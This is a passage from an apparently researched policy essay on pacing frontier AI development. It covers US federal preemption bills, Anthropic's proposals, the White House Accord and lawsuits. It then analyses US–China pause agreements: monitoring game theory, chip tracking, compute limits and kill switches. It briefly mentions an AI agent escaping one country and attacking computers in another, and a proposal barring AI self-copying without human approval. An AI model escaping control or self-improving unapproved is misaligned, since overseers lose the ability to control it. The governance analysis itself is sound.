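Much of the anger at the draft concerned preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, raises the same issue. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill in July. The June version would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while barring states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that this version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

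Hashim says the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Only Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft went further than Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for "surgical" preemption. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas.

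*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues the opposite. A federal law is worth having, in its view, only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. That is a reasonable worry about rules for products sold nationwide. For pacing, the greater danger is a weak federal law that Congress then fails to update while the states can do nothing. State pacing rules could be evaded, though, because a company facing a 90-day waiting period in one state might move the affected research to another.

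Amodei also says that obeying the rules should not shield a company from liability. A developer that waited the full 90 days could still be sued if its model then caused harm, which gives it a reason to do more than the rules require. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is a poor deterrent against the largest catastrophes.

### The administration's position

The Associated Press reported that President Trump signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws, and on 14 September 2026 called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later, the White House produced the Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary commitment by six companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei credits it with advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded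 evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Trump's later remarks were mixed, and so far his policy has changed less than his tone. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

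The administration does support some intervention. It plans to vet models before release, and in mid-2026 it used export controls to keep models off the market. But vetting, like staged release, would do little to slow frontier development. Without a statute, new officials could also change the vetting standards and any right of appeal.

### A standards body, a ban and a lawsuit

Hassabis favours a standards body. Such a body could write better tests than a legislature and revise them faster, but it would still need a statute to make companies take the tests and act on the results.

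Senator Sanders wants to outlaw the most advanced AI, but Congress has not adopted a ban. A ban would need less case-by-case judgement than a licensing system, because regulators would not have to decide whether each model's safeguards are good enough. They would still have to decide which systems are advanced enough to ban, and lawmakers would have to specify what would end the ban.

Other campaigners have gone to court to halt frontier AI development. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Some of these companies already face September's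 antitrust suit over their public support for slowing down, in which they are accused of agreeing to do so.

Those warnings are awkward for the companies, but a judge would still have to find that building the models is an unfair business practice. An order would also bind only the five defendants, while a statute would cover other developers too.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Penalty or remedy | Appeal |
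|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | A government agency | Tests, risk assessments, evaluators' findings | Agency blocks training, internal use or release | A defined administrative process |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions | Imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Court blocks release or use | Higher courts |
| White House Accord | The companies and their boards | Internal controls and audits | None in law | Not applicable |
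| Ban on superintelligence, in the Future of Life Institute's version | Lawmakers | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support, before it ends | Development is illegal | A change in the law |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit | A court in San Francisco | Includes company leaders' own warnings | An order to halt development | Higher courts |

### Who should set the pace

In October 2025, before the debate about pacing, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, said the company was using fear to obtain regulation that suited it. The argument is that a large company can afford mandatory tests, licensed auditors and many evaluators, while a start-up cannot, and that the large company also helps to write the tests and already knows how to pass them. Other conservatives share the suspicion. The Patriot Post asks in *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me,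 Please!'* (2026) who stands to benefit most from the rules, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's call for regulation was received coolly outside Anthropic.

Amodei would limit the rules to companies near the frontier, which answers part of this concern because most start-ups would be exempt. But a start-up that caught up with the leaders would still have to meet rules written around the leaders' practices.

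Sacks also argues that heavy regulation could lose the United States its race with China. Estimates of the delay and of the American lead give him some support. Gould and Bostock projected that a 60-day waiting period would cause a four-month delay. If China kept its present speed, that could use up between half and all of the lead the AI Futures Project estimates the United States has, though the project expects China to slow down too. Amodei's answer is to combine the rules with export controls and tighter security, so his plan depends on Washington enforcing those as well as the waiting period.

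Karpf is equally suspicious of Anthropic but wants more government. He believes Amodei is sincere in his concern but puts his commercial ambitions first, and will revise his proposals when they get in Anthropic's way. Karpf thinks bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Without similar requirements and fines, he expects embedded evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

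Pay is part of the problem. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for those jobs, and that evaluators who earn the same will probably depend on the industry's own funders. The Anthropic job offer that a member of METR's team declined is an early example. Karpf would rather see regulators such as the FTC enforce existing law more aggressively.

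Amodei now agrees with some of this. In his November essay, he proposes making evaluators compulsory and warns that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But his account of past legislation supports Karpf on who has the power. He says that SB 1047, a stricter California bill of 2024, was almost certain to fail unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that SB 53's drafters had to compromise for the same reason. Amodei, who spent weeks on SB 1047 and drafted alternative versions himself, presents this as political realism. It probably is, but it also means that the companies nearly had a veto over their own regulation.

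Lawmakers need the companies' knowledge of how training works, but they do not have to let the companies choose or pay the evaluators. An agency could assign evaluators and fund them from a compulsory fee on all frontier developers. That would partly address Karpf's objection, but not Sacks's.

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so many Republicans would have to vote for it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some may be willing, having "seen the consequences of their inaction". State laws don't need the president's signature, and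 Amodei says he will spend the coming months lobbying state legislatures as well as Congress.

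## Slowing down by agreement between countries

A US pacing law would bind only American developers, so the US lead over China limits how long it can delay development. The AI Futures Project estimates this delay at about a year, but thinks an international agreement could allow a delay of years and potentially decades. If both countries stop, neither gains on the other, and the pause can continue for as long as both prefer it to a race.

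In Gan's simulations, a full race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause lowers the risk to 29% if only the leader pauses, and to 27% if both countries do. The benefit of a joint pause is that it can last longer without the follower overtaking the leader. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to about 7%, and a 36-month one to 2.3%. But if finishing first doesn't end the danger from the other country's AI, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79%, because the follower learns about safety more slowly and has yet to go through the dangerous stage.

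The United States and China would also have to bring in other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only those two stopped, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. An agreement has to settle which countries join, what they limit, how they check one another and what happens if one breaks the agreement.

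An agreement between countries takes longer to arrange than a domestic rule. The AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find it harder to agree on auditors. It warns that without preparation, each might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a while.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks how long two countries would keep up a joint pause if each could cheat in secret. The leader starts six months ahead. Both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, so the gap stays the same. If the follower starts a secret programme on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.7 months.

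The catch-up time falls because chips keep accumulating. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's model, so after two years each country has 16 times as much. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research is four times as fast. The catch-up time falls by only about half because the follower also copies from the leader, and extra chips don't speed up the copying.

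The leader can respond to cheating by restarting its own research, but it has to discover the cheating before the follower catches up. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one that is caught ends up in a race. If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating doesn't pay when

2.5 ≥ *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2

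This requires *p* to be at least 32%. If inspectors would make an average of *m* discoveries a month, their chance of making at least one in *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383 / *w*. A leader with less time to respond therefore needs more monitoring.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, where *m* is the monitoring rate in discoveries a month. A country gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will accept a rate of at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 discoveries a month. That rate is enough only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months.

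| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries needed per month | Value of pausing after monitoring costs (racing = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time passes 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, each country would rather race than pay for the inspections it needs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If the leader needs a month to restart its research after a discovery, support for the agreement ends at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9.

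The countries could also extend the agreement by requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research and checking that it does. In a 36-month pause, this cuts the remaining risk by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the risk in the example, which raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries then gain more from the agreement and less from breaking it, so they support it until month 25.5.

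#### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan chose the values that governments place on each outcome, and says that no evidence guides the main ones, so month 19 is not a forecast. The example also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that pauses for all 36 months still reaches the final level of capability first, because it has far more research capacity. The timing therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to attack.

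The follower in the example is also quite weak. If it had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day. In that case, the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

A more awkward assumption is that the leader would restart the race after discovering a breach. In Gan's example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. At the 80% chance used in the simulations, the leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart the race doesn't deter a breach until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. In that case, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A more dangerous race increases the need for an agreement but makes it less believable that either country would restart the race to enforce one.

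The catch-up time shrinks because compute grows, regardless of the values Gan chose. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would therefore stop it from shrinking.

### Three designs

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty in November 2025 that would limit training by the total number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would stop very large training runs. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes "Plan A", which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction.

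| | Draft treaty | Compute pause button | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins | US and China lead, then nearly all states | All countries | US and China first, then others with major AI programmes or parts of the chip supply chain |
| What they limit | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Training above a set amount, such as 10^25 FLOP | All new training at first; later a five-year pause at the level of top human experts |
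| How they check | Chip tracking, inspectors in data centres, interviews | Chip registry, checks on buyers, controls built into chips | Declared compute, audited data centres, published research |
| After a breach | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of the project if needed | Seizure of chips, fines | Destruction of chips added since the deal |

The draft treaty is the strictest proposal. It would limit training to less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, although people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. They expect the halt to last as long as necessary, possibly decades. They admit that it would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

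Plan A lets AI advance further before the long pause. In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, which delays superintelligence by ten years. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the deal opens with a shorter worldwide pause in training while the countries negotiate. Each country then regulates its own companies, and the others verify what they do. This seems easier for governments to accept than the treaty's US–Chinese executive council, but it depends even more on inspections, because no shared authority approves training runs beforehand.

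Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" is a list of tools that a treaty could use, rather than a treaty itself. One tool is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence. They acknowledge that many of the hardware controls are not ready, so the first agreement would probably have to rely on inspectors.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

All three designs focus on chips because frontier training needs thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Under the draft treaty, governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

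If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP and about a week to reach 10^22, the level at which training needs approval. The rule therefore makes it very slow to break the main limit with a single small cluster, but leaves smaller runs fairly easy to hide.

Inspectors must also find out what declared chips are being used for. At first they would need continuing physical access to tell training from ordinary use. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips could do some of the checking, so fewer visits would be needed. The AI Futures Project suggests network taps, which record the traffic between machines, and equipment that restricts a data centre to running existing models. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and might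 add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These figures don't account for the secrets a government might reveal by allowing inspections.

They also report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. This is less reassuring during a pause, when the open projects would not be advancing. By Gan's square-root rule, a secret project with 1% of the leader's research compute would progress at a tenth of the leader's speed, so in five years it could make as much progress as the leader would in six months at full speed. A single project would be unlikely to obtain all the world's undeclared chips, but it could also copy published methods.

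*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that members of the Plan A team had different intuitions about covert projects and that their modelling remains very uncertain. This uncertainty matters more the longer the pause lasts, because a hidden project has more time to work.

### Why better algorithms weaken the limits

A limit on training compute becomes looser as researchers learn to do more with each calculation. Carlsmith cites a rate at which the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run at the treaty's limit four years from now would produce a model that would take 64 times as much compute to train today.

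Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly lower the limit to reflect models that reach a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. This works only if the more efficient method becomes known. A country that found a much more efficient method in secret could stay under the official limit and still build a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict the research itself, and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. The research restrictions are the hardest part of their treaty to verify, because a small team can work on an algorithm without a recognisable building or much equipment. Scientists would probably also resent this part most.

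Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and makes companies publish their algorithms. Publication makes secret breakthroughs at declared companies less likely. It also gives those companies less reason to look for new methods, since their rivals would benefit too. But a covert project would also benefit from the published algorithms. Publication is probably the better choice while inspectors can account for almost all chips, and research limits become more important if many chips are missing.

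### Chips that pile up during an agreement

Chip production is also a problem if the agreement ends. If compute continued to double every six months, a country would have about 1,000 times as much after a five-year pause. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of overhang "dry tinder". Either country might break the agreement early because it feared the other was about to.

The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would give its rival kill switches for the chips it added after the deal, or build new data centres in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the machines without killing anyone. If the agreement collapsed, both countries would have roughly as much compute as when it began.

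Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests, and that vulnerable data centres could invite seizure or a pre-emptive attack. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each side has weapons that would survive a first strike, but a government that expected to lose its data centres might rush to use them. A false alarm could also destroy years of investment.

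Kill switches also would not limit a cheating country until somebody discovered the breach, and before then it could secretly use the larger stock of chips. Production quotas, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include among their tools, would address both problems by keeping the stock small. However, countries would give up useful computing every year under quotas, whereas under mutual destruction they would lose their chips only if the agreement failed. For a long pause, quotas still look safer to me than a system in which each side can wreck the other's economy at short notice.

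### What arms control shows

Rivals have made agreements like this before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons while each still had thousands of them. Gan points out that a 1989 American assessment of the START treaty separated three questions: whether inspectors could collect the information, whether any cheating would matter, and whether there would be time to respond. The answers were fairly reassuring for nuclear weapons, since a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance much, but a few months of secret AI progress might change it significantly.

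Inspectors can count chips as they can missiles, but a missile has one purpose, while the same chip can be used to serve customers in the morning and train a model in the afternoon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer parallel for a ban on research. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining. This is a strong argument against relying on promises about laboratories, but not against agreements with inspections.

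Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But manufacturers had substitutes for many of these chemicals, and no substitute offers what the builders of superintelligence hope to gain. The Paris Agreement on climate change also has almost universal membership, but its members set their own targets. That arrangement would be far too loose for a pause that one defector could ruin.

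Gan also cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who can tell what a training cluster is doing may also learn how to copy it or where to attack it. Gan's monitoring cost does not include this risk, so governments might refuse inspections earlier than the example suggests.

More encouragingly, cooperation is easier among a few countries with a great deal at stake, and two countries could largely decide whether AI development slows. John Strand, a security specialist quoted by Collins (2026) in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, compares the present to the start of the nuclear arms race. He notes that the danger eventually forced the rivals to at least start talking about limits.

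### How China has responded

China's first public response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Collins reports that Beijing called the talk of a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance. Amodei had called a Chinese lead a grave danger and asked for tighter chip controls, so the response is weak evidence of how China would answer a proposal for equal limits. President Trump was also unenthusiastic, saying that he wanted to keep the American lead.

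Less than two weeks later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The next round of talks was due in November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

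The two governments used different terms for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had accepted "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. But the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says "AI". The difference is harmless here, but it would matter in a treaty that banned superintelligence.

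The channel does not limit anyone's development, but it could be useful if an AI agent escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, because the first country's government could explain that it was an accident. It might also shorten the delay between discovering a suspected breach and deciding what to do, and that delay matters a good deal in Gan's example. The channel carries only what each side chooses to report, so it cannot replace inspections. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay.

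The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. The two leaders nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That phrase could mean almost anything, and a single report on a finance site is thin evidence that the two governments agreed on limits.

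Some Chinese experts have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University joined Western colleagues such as Yoshua Bengio in proposing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule resembles the limit on self-improvement that Amodei now wants, so the idea is not purely American. However, the scientists did not represent the Chinese government, and their proposal included no method of inspection.

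Chinese state media and commentators are more suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that they thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Such partnerships could help bring more countries into an agreement, but they also give China a way to build influence without one.

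Chip controls remain the main obstacle. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei wants to keep such controls while negotiating on safety. Gan's model gives this position some support, since a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up. But a follower also has less reason to honour an agreement if it expects to do badly without one. If the leader would win 55% of strategic control in a race instead of 50%, with Gan's other assumptions unchanged, support for the pause ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9.
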